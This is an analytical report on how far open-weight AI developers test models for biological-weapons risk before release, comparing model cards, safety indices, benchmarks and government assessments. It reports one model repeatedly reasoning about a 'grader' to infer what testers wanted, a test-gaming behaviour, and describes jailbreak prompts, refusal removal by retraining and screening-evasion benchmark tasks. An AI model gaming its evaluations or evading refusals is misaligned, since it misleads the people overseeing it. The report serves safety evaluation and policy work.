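Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model outscored experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder form of the virology test, but it gives a very different impression from a chart showing steady improvement over older models.

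OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer. An improvement appeared when SecureBio later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, in which a model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

All three models are closed. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because the companies had promised to test for chemical and biological risk and had published more than most. They noted that some other developers had released too little to score. Their study therefore covers only the better reports as of spring 2025. Given what Casper and colleagues found, most open-weight developers would probably do worse, but checking this would require scoring their reports against STREAM.

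### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, and seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. The six indicators in one area, risk assessment, cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the company tried to bring those capabilities out, human uplift trials, independent review of the tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

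| Company | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D- | No |
| Z.ai | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

The four companies with an F are all known mainly for open-weight models, while the three with the highest grade keep their strongest models closed. However, the index grades each company on its current flagship, so OpenAI's C+ mostly reflects its closed models and cannot be applied to gpt-oss. Google's grade is likewise weak evidence about Gemma. The index also leaves out Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

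A company may have run tests and still received an F. Experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The grade covers all dangerous capabilities together, so a company that tested carefully for biology and did nothing else could receive a poor mark.

The index is more informative than a count based on documents alone because its survey covered matters companies had not published, including outside testing before release. Z.ai answered the survey and still received an F, so its grade is somewhat better evidence of weak practice than the F given to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, which the experts graded on public material alone.

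### Biological models

The best-known figure for biological models comes from Epoch AI, which found safeguards on about 3% of some 370 models, or roughly 11. The 3% figure does not apply to Epoch AI's later collection of 1,196 models, which is a different sample.

This figure concerns safeguards, which are separate from tests. A university group might add a safeguard to a biological model by removing human viruses from its training data, but never test the effect. Another group might test its model, find nothing worrying and publish the weights without adding a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2 excluded data and tested the result, so they would be included in counts of both safeguards and tests. The developers of Protein Set Transformer kept the human viruses and argued that the risk was low, so they would appear in neither count.

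The 3% also depends on which models are counted. Many biological models predict things that have little to do with pathogens, and safeguards on those would achieve nothing. If, hypothetically, 40 of the 370 models could be useful to an attacker, the share of those 40 with safeguards could be anywhere from zero to 27.5%, depending on how many of the 11 models with safeguards were among them.

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, the 2025 survey by Webster and colleagues, helps with this problem because it rates tools by their potential for misuse. Of the 57 tools it examined in detail, it rated 13 as high-risk, and eight of these (14% of the 57) were fully open source. That share can't be applied to all 1,107 tools in the survey, because Webster and colleagues picked the 57 for being advanced.

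The index measures how dangerous the tools could be, not how many have been tested. A researcher could combine its approach with Epoch AI's by searching the documents of each of the 13 high-potential tools for a safeguard and, separately, for a test. There are few enough tools that the researcher could also write to every developer. The results would be more useful than another percentage for biological models in general.

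### Why the percentages cannot be combined

Three of the results are close to 3%, but they measure different things, so they don't establish an overall testing rate for open models. One of RAND's 37 families (2.7%) met all four approaches, SemiAnalysis matched a safety result to 3.6% of Chinese releases, and Epoch AI found safeguards on about 3% of biological models. Pooling them gives 43 successes among 1,264 cases (3.4%), but that total combines families with single models, and a demanding standard for tests with the presence of any safeguard.

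| Count | What was sampled | What counted | Risks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paskov and colleagues | 37 open-weight families | Meeting all four RAND approaches | Risks specific to open weights | 1 |
| Casper and colleagues | 10 open-weight families | Mention of tests on altered versions | All safety | 1 |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 popular models | One word from the CBRN list | CBRN, very loosely | 256 |
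| SemiAnalysis | 857 Chinese releases | Published result for that model | All safety | 31 |
| Epoch AI | About 370 biological models | Any safeguard | Biological misuse | About 11 |

Counting families instead of individual models can greatly change the percentage tested. Suppose gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in two sizes, were the only open-weight family with a worst-case test. The percentage tested would be 10% if Casper's ten families were counted, but 0.4% in a sample of 500 separate models. Qwen is also one of the ten families, but it would account for 96 of the 500 models, or 19.2%. If Alibaba changed its template to include a paragraph on biological testing in every Qwen card, the percentage of models with reported testing would rise by 19 percentage points.

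The difference between safeguards and tests is just as large within a single sample. For six of Casper's ten model families, developers mention safety in the choice of training data. For one, they report testing altered versions, which is the kind of test that open weights call for. An accurate reporting rate for leading open-weight developers could therefore be 60% or 10%, depending on whether it counts the safeguard or the test.

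Counts of published safety results across all risks at least give an upper limit for biosecurity results. If SemiAnalysis found every published result, then no more than 31 of the 857 Chinese releases had a published biosecurity result for that specific model, and no more than nine had one by launch. The true numbers are probably lower, because a safety result may concern insults, privacy or political bias. The same reasoning does not apply to the 256 model cards, because mentioning a word is different from reporting a result.

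For language models, separate counts suggest that published tests of altered versions are rare among leading open-weight families and that published results of any kind are rare among Chinese releases. None of the counts gives the share of open-weight language models that had a biosecurity test before release.

### Tests that nobody reported

A company that publishes nothing may have tested its model and kept the results private, for reasons such as secrecy or lack of time. The published record for the 857 Chinese releases therefore shows only that at least 3.6% had a safety test.

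An unreported test gives outsiders little reason to trust a model, because they have no evidence to check. Whether companies are failing to test or only failing to report matters more to governments, because the remedies differ. A duty to publish would solve much of the problem if companies are already testing. If they aren't, they would have no results to publish, and governments would have to require the tests or pay for them.

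A reviewer can narrow the gap by recording developers that don't mention a test separately from those that say they didn't run one. The model card that Chae and colleagues propose would help, because it has a space for everything the developer did not evaluate. It also includes questions about outside red-teaming and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Its sample questions on particular subjects cover medicine, law, self-harm and child safety but not biological weapons, so a reviewer interested in biosecurity would need to add questions about those.

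A thorough search would cover technical reports, research papers, company policies and the websites of outside testers, in Chinese as well as English. Archived copies of these sources can show whether a result was public on the day the model was released. The reviewer should then send each company the draft entry for its model, as Reed and colleagues did, and ask for corrections.

Asking companies directly works only if they answer, and just five of the nine in the Future of Life Institute's index returned the survey. But even a modest number of replies can narrow the range of possible testing rates from 3.6%–100% to one that a government could use. Suppose a reviewer picked 50 at random from the 826 Chinese releases without a matched result, and the companies answered for 30 of them and produced dated records of a test for six. The rate in this group would be 12% if none of the 20 unanswered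 cases had a test, and 52% if all of them did. Adding the 31 releases with published results gives between 15% and 54% of all 857, before allowing for sampling error. The sample size and replies in this example are invented.

Companies might still report tests they never ran. STREAM's arrangement for sensitive details offers a way to check, since an independent body could examine the private record and confirm the model version, the date, the active safeguards and the subject of the test without publishing the questions or scores. The date is especially important for open weights, because a test completed after release is too late to prevent it.

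## Cases of developers that tested or did not

The documents published with individual models often show which version the developer tested, who ran the tests and whether a bad result could have stopped the release, details that a count of published tests cannot show. The cases below range from a Swiss university project, whose safety lead made a formal recommendation about the model's release, to Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose announcement and model card report no biology test.

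### Apertus 1.5: tests that could block a release

Apertus is a family of fully open language models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. Version 1.5, released in October 2026, has 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single likely and severe risk can be enough to block a release, however good the average safety score is.

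Before release, the team tested every candidate version by hand, alongside a copy it had modified not to refuse requests. Testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They included Serbian because the models' training data contained less of it. They held long conversations with the unmodified version in which they pretended to have an innocent interest. The decision-makers then received the full test report and the safety and security lead's recommendation for or against release.

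The weapons tests covered explosives as well as CBRN. The altered copies produced realistic-looking instructions, but none that the testers examined contained enough information to make a weapon at home or went beyond what was already on the web. The models refused less often in Serbian. The team judged the candidates safe to release.

The tests of Apertus did not cover making biological weapons. Xu and colleagues assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, who would lack the specialised equipment. They add that biological weapons tests matter for the most advanced models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized one like Apertus. However, they mark the whole CBRNE category as "Evaluated" in their summary of risks, so anyone compiling a register from that summary would wrongly record a biological weapons test.

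The exclusion is reasonable for an attacker without a laboratory, but much harder to justify for a biologist who already works in one and can also download the model. The team could have tested the altered copies on laboratory troubleshooting questions to check whether the models were as weak in biology as it assumed.

Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, could have filled this gap. The team gave it early access to the candidates to assess their CBRNE capabilities, and gave outside evaluators the copies without refusals. The account of the weapons tests contains no findings from Spiez, though it includes those of the security company Orange Cyberdefense, which found the models of limited use for hacking and well below other common open-weight models. Spiez's access therefore does not show that a biology test was completed. The team offers its full review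 on request and keeps its test criteria private because they could help an attacker.

The published results do include WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues used in their filtering experiment. The smaller Apertus model scored 53.5% and the larger one 56.7%, each about two points above its predecessor. Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, scored 57.1%. The larger Apertus model therefore appears to add little hazardous knowledge to what people could already download, although the team gives no separate score for biology.

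Refusals offered limited protection even in the published version. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of plainly harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used human-written prompts designed to get around refusals. Xu and colleagues describe the models' limited capability as their main defence against misuse. A more capable Apertus model could lose that defence, and the team would then have a stronger reason to do biosecurity testing.

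The project also showed the value of giving outsiders early access. A month before release, 15 organisations tested whether the weights worked properly with other software. They found problems that internal testing had missed, including a faulty setting that let the larger model invent the results of software tools it had called. These were ordinary technical faults, but the team could correct them before the public downloaded the weights.

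### Code World Model: comparison with existing open models

Meta built Code World Model to write software and reason about it, but tested it in biology as well as hacking. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the 32-billion-parameter model with three open-weight models from 2025: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The biology tests were public exams, private ones from SecureBio, and two that Meta developed with the company Frontier Design Group and outside experts. For one of Meta's tests, the experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, wrote 60 laboratory protocols for them and produced 400 multiple-choice questions. This let Meta test skills relevant to weapons without writing instructions for a real weapon.

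| Test (score in %) | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | Not given |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 33.0 |
| Mistakes in protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | Not given |
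| Meta's protocol questions | 43.6 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | Not given |

A model built for programming roughly matched human experts on three of these tests, so a developer cannot assume that a model's intended use limits its abilities in biology.

Meta concluded that Code World Model consistently performed at or below the level of the other models. This is slightly overstated, because Code World Model beat two of them on BioLP-Bench, and its lead over Qwen3-Coder was larger than the margins of error. But gpt-oss-120b beat it on every test in the table, so an attacker gained little from the new model. This argument holds despite the age of the comparison models, because the newer open-weight models available by May 2026 could only reduce the marginal risk.

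Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Meta did not retrain the model to make it more dangerous. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a poor assumption for open weights, because one expert can alter a model and publish the result. Meta acknowledged that such retraining was a valuable test and said it intended to try it on future models.

Code World Model did not refuse any of the WMDP questions, so removing refusals might have changed little. Extra training in biology could have raised its scores, but an attacker could give the same training to gpt-oss-120b, which started with higher scores. Meta's conclusion about marginal risk would therefore probably have been the same after a worst-case test, but only running one could confirm this.

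Meta gives the lack of added risk as its reason for publishing the weights, so the assessment could in principle have stopped the release, but the model was unlikely to fail. Code World Model is a small programming model, and it would have had to outperform much larger rivals in biology to raise concern. One of them, Qwen3-Coder, has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many. Meta rated the risk "moderate" under its safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework. The policy describes two outcomes to avoid: medium-impact biological or chemical weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people. Meta did not say what test score would indicate either outcome.

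### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: measuring and reducing hacking skill

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than either of those models. The company announced K3 on its product site in July and promised to release the weights by July 27 (Kimi, 2026). The announcement covers programming, office work, chip design and video editing. In the section on limitations, Moonshot warns that K3 may act without being asked and becomes unstable if software discards its earlier reasoning, but does not mention misuse.

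Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 gives results on 45 benchmarks, none of them a test of dangerous biology. The closest is GPQA Diamond, the general science exam, on which K3 scored 93.5%, the same score Moonshot reports for the closed model GPT-5.5. In a footnote about a programming benchmark, Moonshot lists how often rival models refused tasks or handed them to another model, but gives no such figure for K3.

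Neither document reports a biology test. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mainly covers the model's design and training, and may leave out tests the company ran.

Companies that distribute the model may not test it themselves. NVIDIA (2026) began offering K3 through its own service in August, with a model card that repeats ten of Moonshot's benchmark results and lists the testing data as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA makes users responsible for adding safeguards before they build the model into a product. Its card therefore gives businesses no more information about K3's biological risk than Moonshot's does.

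Three months later, Moonshot took much more care over hacking. According to the Kimi announcement in October, K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot then used an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the model with a version trained with that material included.

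| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The comparison resembles the controlled filtering experiments described earlier. The cuts removed about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3. They also lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's open-weight rival to below it, which met Moonshot's stated aim on this test. However, the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

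The published figures don't show how well the cuts would survive retraining. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so it made the cuts after the original pretraining, when filtering offers less protection against an attacker. Both sets of weights are public, so someone could train either model on the missing material.

It is unclear whether Moonshot ran an equivalent biology test on K3.1 Pro. The company was clearly able to identify a dangerous skill, train two versions of a very large model and measure the difference. A first biology test would be much simpler, because benchmarks such as SecureBio's already exist and Moonshot would only need to arrange access to them.

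Moonshot also offered each model online before publishing its weights, which left up to 11 days for testing K3 and up to 12 for K3.1 Pro. The British and American government institutes completed their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before K3's weights were due, although they too concentrated on hacking. That is enough time to run question benchmarks but not a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues'. Moonshot had already promised publication dates, so it would have had to break a public promise to delay or withhold the weights after a bad result.

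### GLM-5.2 and other recent releases

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch, according to The Next Web. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI and Meta both have one. Without a framework, outsiders cannot tell what test result, if any, would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

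Z.ai may have run biology tests despite the missing framework, but its earlier record gives little reason to think so. Casper and colleagues looked for five safety techniques in the documents for GLM-4.5, including tests of altered versions of the model, and found no mention of any of them. Outside biology tests of GLM-5.2 came after its release.

Some developers publish extensive safety results that don't make clear how a model would perform in the hands of an attacker. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, published in November, with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Another language model graded 16,458 answers from each model, covering 88 kinds of safety task in English. The developers also tested K2-Horizon as an agent on 311 tasks, some openly malicious and others containing hidden instructions meant to mislead it. They ran the same tests on Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek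 model for comparison.

These tests measure how a model behaves in use, including whether it complies with harmful requests. They help a company choose a model for its customers, but a biosecurity reviewer would need a separate capability score.

### The releases compared

Where the table lists "not established" or "not checked", the developer may still have run a test. The row for OpenAI's gpt-oss summarises the worst-case study described earlier, and the row for Reflection AI's Beam refers to its small human uplift trial.

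| Release | Biology test by the developer | Tested an altered version? | Outside involvement | Effect on the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Several benchmarks | Yes | SecureBio tested it; METR reviewed the method | Contributed to the decision to publish |
| Code World Model, report dated May 2026 | Public and private benchmarks | No | Experts helped to write tests | Meta's stated reason for publishing |
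| Kimi K3, July 2026 | None in the announcement or model card | None in those documents | Government institutes tested hacking | None stated |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Biology tests after release | No published safety framework |
| Apertus 1.5, October 2026 | WMDP; manual tests left out biological weapons | Yes, in manual tests | Spiez had access; no findings reported | Results could block release |
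| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Not established | Hacking only: versions with and without cuts | Not established | Moonshot cut hacking material first |
| Beam, November 2026 | Small uplift trial | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| K2-Horizon, November 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Latest open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

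Developers of stronger models do not always publish more thorough tests. The larger Apertus model has a fortieth of K3's parameters, and Meta's programming model has even fewer. Both developers had good reason to expect reassuring results, and both published detailed accounts of their tests. Moonshot had more reason to test K3 for biological risk, but its announcement and model card contain no results from such tests.

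Written policies seem to influence whether developers test for biological weapons risks or explain why they don't. OpenAI and Meta had named biological weapons as a danger in their safety frameworks, and both tested for them. The Apertus team worked from published lists of AI risks, which include CBRN weapons, and gave its reasons for leaving biological weapons out. Outsiders can dispute those reasons, which they can't do when a developer never mentions the subject. These few cases can't show that a policy causes a company to test, because a company already worried about biological weapons is more likely both to write a policy and to test.

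A developer's nationality alone is a poor explanation of whether it tests its models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, went further than Meta by measuring a dangerous skill and changing its model before publishing the weights. It chose to test hacking, which the British and American institutes had tested in K3 that summer. Moonshot's practice changed within three months, so a developer's record on one model is weak evidence of how it will treat the next.

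## Tests by governments and independent groups

Once a model's weights are public, any group with enough computing power can test it without the developer's permission. Several groups have tested models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose developers published little or nothing about biological risk. Their work shows that some of the tests missing from developers' documents were practical and would have been informative. However, most of the results came after the models were available to download.

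### Biology skills of recent open-weight models

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web, the model was only a few months behind the closed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both subjects, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web gives no scores, so the lag cannot be stated more precisely from its article.

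CAISI tested the same model at greater length but ran no capability test specific to biology. The closest test it ran was FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 solved 74.5% of them, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap could be due to chance. This fits SaferAI's finding, though olympiad results are a poor guide to skill in a virology laboratory.

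SecureBio's ABC-Bench provides more relevant scores for two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Liu and colleagues set three tasks: designing DNA, programming a robot, and disguising a DNA sequence so that a supplier's safety screening would miss it. Each model attempted each task ten times. The human experts had doctorates in biology or equivalent experience, at least two years of programming experience, and up to five hours per task. The scores below exclude refused attempts.

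| Model | Weights | DNA fragments | Evading screening | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 91% | Refused all | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 100%, but refused over half | Refused all | 90% |
| Human experts (average) | – | 33% | 22% | 20% |

Both open-weight models scored at least twice the experts' average on every task. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because the experts had to write code for jobs they would normally do by hand or with dedicated design software. Among the closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly outscored both open-weight models, while GPT-5.4 only equalled Kimi K2.5 on the robot task.

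The prompt for the screening task concealed its purpose. GPT-5.4 and the two newest Claude models detected the danger and refused every attempt, while the open-weight models rarely refused anything. Users of the published versions would have got more help with this task from Kimi K2.5 than from GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 was better at designing DNA fragments. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered even more help than Kimi K2.5, so keeping weights closed did not by itself prevent misuse.

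OpenAI's August 2025 model card for gpt-oss mentions the ABC-Bench tasks, so developers of later models could have asked SecureBio to run those tasks before release. Moonshot and Alibaba may have run similar tests privately.

The available biology results for Kimi K3 concern ordinary research. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of the company's tests of drug development and molecular data analysis. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about five months before Moonshot announced K3. This suggests that the lag in biology is similar to the lags others have measured for general ability and hacking.

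K3's reasoning also constantly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and it spent a lot of time trying to infer what the test's writers wanted. LatchBio had not noticed this in any other model. A model that does this may do better on tests than in ordinary use.

Refusals make it harder to measure the lag. In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard of its biology scores, with an index that combines several tests. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse more tasks. If evaluators count refusals as failures, a closed model's score falls when its developer adds a safeguard, and open-weight rivals appear to catch up without improving. Leaving out the refused tasks, as Liu and colleagues did, is fairer but can also mislead if a model refuses mainly the hardest ones.

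### BioTIER's results on refusals

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals across 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions. Of these, 249 seek information that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the researchers think models should refuse to answer them for anyone except vetted testers. Another 149 concern risky research that models should discuss only with verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though many touch on sensitive subjects, and models should answer them all.

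The researchers asked each model every question ten times. They recorded a refusal when the developer's filter blocked the request or the reply left out the substance of what the user had asked for. Three other language models judged the replies by majority vote. On July 2, 2026, the researchers repeated the test on four closed models to see whether the results were stable.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous questions refused | Refused in July retest |
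|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 37.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | – |

The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the 398 questions in the two dangerous sets. Kimi K2.5, its successor K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all refused fewer than 30%. All four models must have answered some of the 249 most dangerous questions, because a model that refused only those would have scored 62.6%. In an average round, gpt-oss-120b must have answered about 60 or more of them.

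The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered over 98%. The harmless questions it didn't answer were mostly on subjects close to the dangerous ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points between May and July, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. A developer can therefore make a model considerably safer in this respect without making it much less useful.

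Before Google added an external filter to Gemini, the model refused slightly fewer of the dangerous questions than gpt-oss-120b did. The filter put Gemini well ahead, but a filter can't give an open-weight model the same lasting protection.

Filters can also distort tests of open-weight models. In a small self-published study, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 both through Moonshot's own service with a filter active and through another company that hosted the published weights without one. A refusal in the first set-up might come from the filter rather than the weights. The set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so either the filter or the reasoning could explain a difference in refusals. CAISI avoided the filter problem when testing GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers.

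GLM-5.2 refused a third of BioTIER's dangerous questions but none of SaferAI's biology tasks, probably because BioTIER's questions are directly about dangerous subjects, while SaferAI's tasks could have an innocent purpose. CAISI saw a similar pattern in hacking, where GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks on real software flaws. A developer that tests only openly dangerous requests could therefore overestimate how often its model will refuse users who word their requests carefully.

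CAISI's biology questions were also limited because they measured whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. GLM-5.2 gave more detail than the American models, but some of that detail might have been wrong. CAISI tried publicly known prompts for getting around refusals, too. These often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so the prompts would have been of limited use to an attacker.

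BioTIER doesn't check accuracy either, and Marshall and colleagues describe its results as an upper bound on the information a user could get. The lack of an accuracy check matters most for DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. Adding five more models raised the total to only 388, so a user would get few extra answers by trying them too. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model, and its answers may be worse than those of a newer one that refuses more often.

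The benchmark also revealed a weakness that many developers share. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous subject, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. That subject accounted for over 40% of the dangerous questions that the four most cautious models answered. A developer that tested only its own model with its own questions might have missed this. Developers can now use BioTIER to check for this weakness and correct it before they release a model.

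BioTIER consists of single questions in English, without attempts to trick the model or wear it down over a long conversation. The tests of Apertus suggest that language matters, since those models refused less often in Serbian. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the questions or the analysis.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

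The British and American government institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot put the model online. Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights was four days later, so it could still have withheld them.

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 only on hacking. In one exercise, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

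In the other exercise, K3 had to exploit 41 recent flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never gained the most serious kind of control, which lets an attacker run any program. The leading closed models gained that control on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exercise.

The assessment could be used to argue for or against release. K3 was well behind the best closed models but clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in that field. Publishing the weights would therefore let anyone download a model better at hacking than those already available. The institutes did not say whether Moonshot should release the weights, and TechInformed confirms that the company later did.

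The institutes could probably have included some biology tests. CAISI already had a private set of sensitive biology questions, which it had used on GLM-5.2 earlier that month, and asking them takes far less preparation than simulating a company network. But the arrangements for hosting K3 allowed the institutes to run only some of their hacking tests, and may have restricted biology tests too. The questions would have measured K3's willingness to answer, so the institutes would also have needed a test of its capability.

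Several days of access to a hosted model would not have been enough for a worst-case test, because evaluators who can only send requests to a model cannot retrain it. They would have needed the weights, or a special arrangement with Moonshot to train a private copy. A government that wants such tests before release will have to agree on access with developers well in advance.

### Timing, computing power and access

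The assessment of K3 was unusually quick. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. Anyone could download the model for a month before the results were public. SecureBio's published results for Kimi K2.5 on ABC-Bench date from June 2026, after Moonshot had released the model's successor, K2.6.

Publishing test results can take longer than the testing itself. In Just Security, a former State Department official writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do. The official cites the K3 assessment as evidence that governments can publish in days when they have clear instructions. A deadline for publishing results could be as useful as faster tests.

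Test results that arrive too late to prevent a model's release can still help businesses decide whether to adopt it and hosting companies decide whether to add a filter. They also give developers of later models a baseline for estimating marginal risk. However, a refusal score is weak evidence of how a modified copy of the model would behave.

Outside groups may also lack the computing power for a worst-case test. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published weights take up about 1.4 terabytes in their compressed four-bit format. That is roughly the total memory of ten H200s, the high-end graphics processors that CAISI used for GLM-5.2. Standard methods for retraining every weight need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 300 H200s. By contrast, the attacks on the small filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* needed only two graphics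 processors.

Cheaper methods that retrain only a small number of added weights are often enough to remove refusals, so a university group could measure a large model's existing knowledge of biology if it could afford to run the model. Adding as much new skill as possible may take fuller retraining. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain every missing worst-case test. CAISI had access to powerful hardware but left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

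Before a model's release, outside testers depend on the developer for access, as they do with a closed model. OpenAI gave SecureBio about a week of access to GPT-5.5. SecureBio says that access varies between developers, companies often decide what testers may examine, and nothing requires developers to act on the findings. It proposes that the US government require independent biology tests for any model the government buys or uses, and limit the legal liability of developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. The purchasing rule would have little influence on a Chinese company that does not sell to the US government.

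## Economic and institutional reasons for skipping tests

Developers rarely explain why they skipped a biosecurity test, so most explanations come from outside observers. No published survey appears to have asked language model developers for their reasons. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked leading companies what they tested and on which version of a model, but not why they left tests out. One company replied that it had tested an earlier version and confirmed the automated results on the final one.

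The nearest thing to a survey of developers is in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, for which Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 54 people connected with Rosetta Commons, a network of protein-design laboratories. When asked how they had evaluated biosecurity in their work, some said they had checked individual proteins for toxicity or allergens, but none described testing a model. The survey did not target developers, so many respondents may use models without developing them, and it did not ask why people skip tests. Curtis and colleagues offered their own reasons, and a few other developers have given theirs in their documentation.

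| Reason | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| The model is too weak, or the likely attacker too limited | Stated by the Apertus team and, for worst-case tests only, by Meta |
| Biological models have no common test, and laboratory checks are costly and dangerous | Stated by protein-design researchers |
| Businesses that use the model should add the safeguards | Stated by a distributor of Kimi K3, but not as a reason to skip tests |
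| Published details could help attackers | Stated by an industry body, but as a reason to withhold details |
| Tests cost too much or take too long | Mostly inferred by evaluators |
| Rivals would get ahead, customers want price and performance, and free weights earn nothing | Inferred from the market |
| Testers are scarce and keep their questions private | Inferred from evaluators' accounts |
| Chinese companies cannot easily use Western testers | Inferred from export rules and the small number of countries involved |

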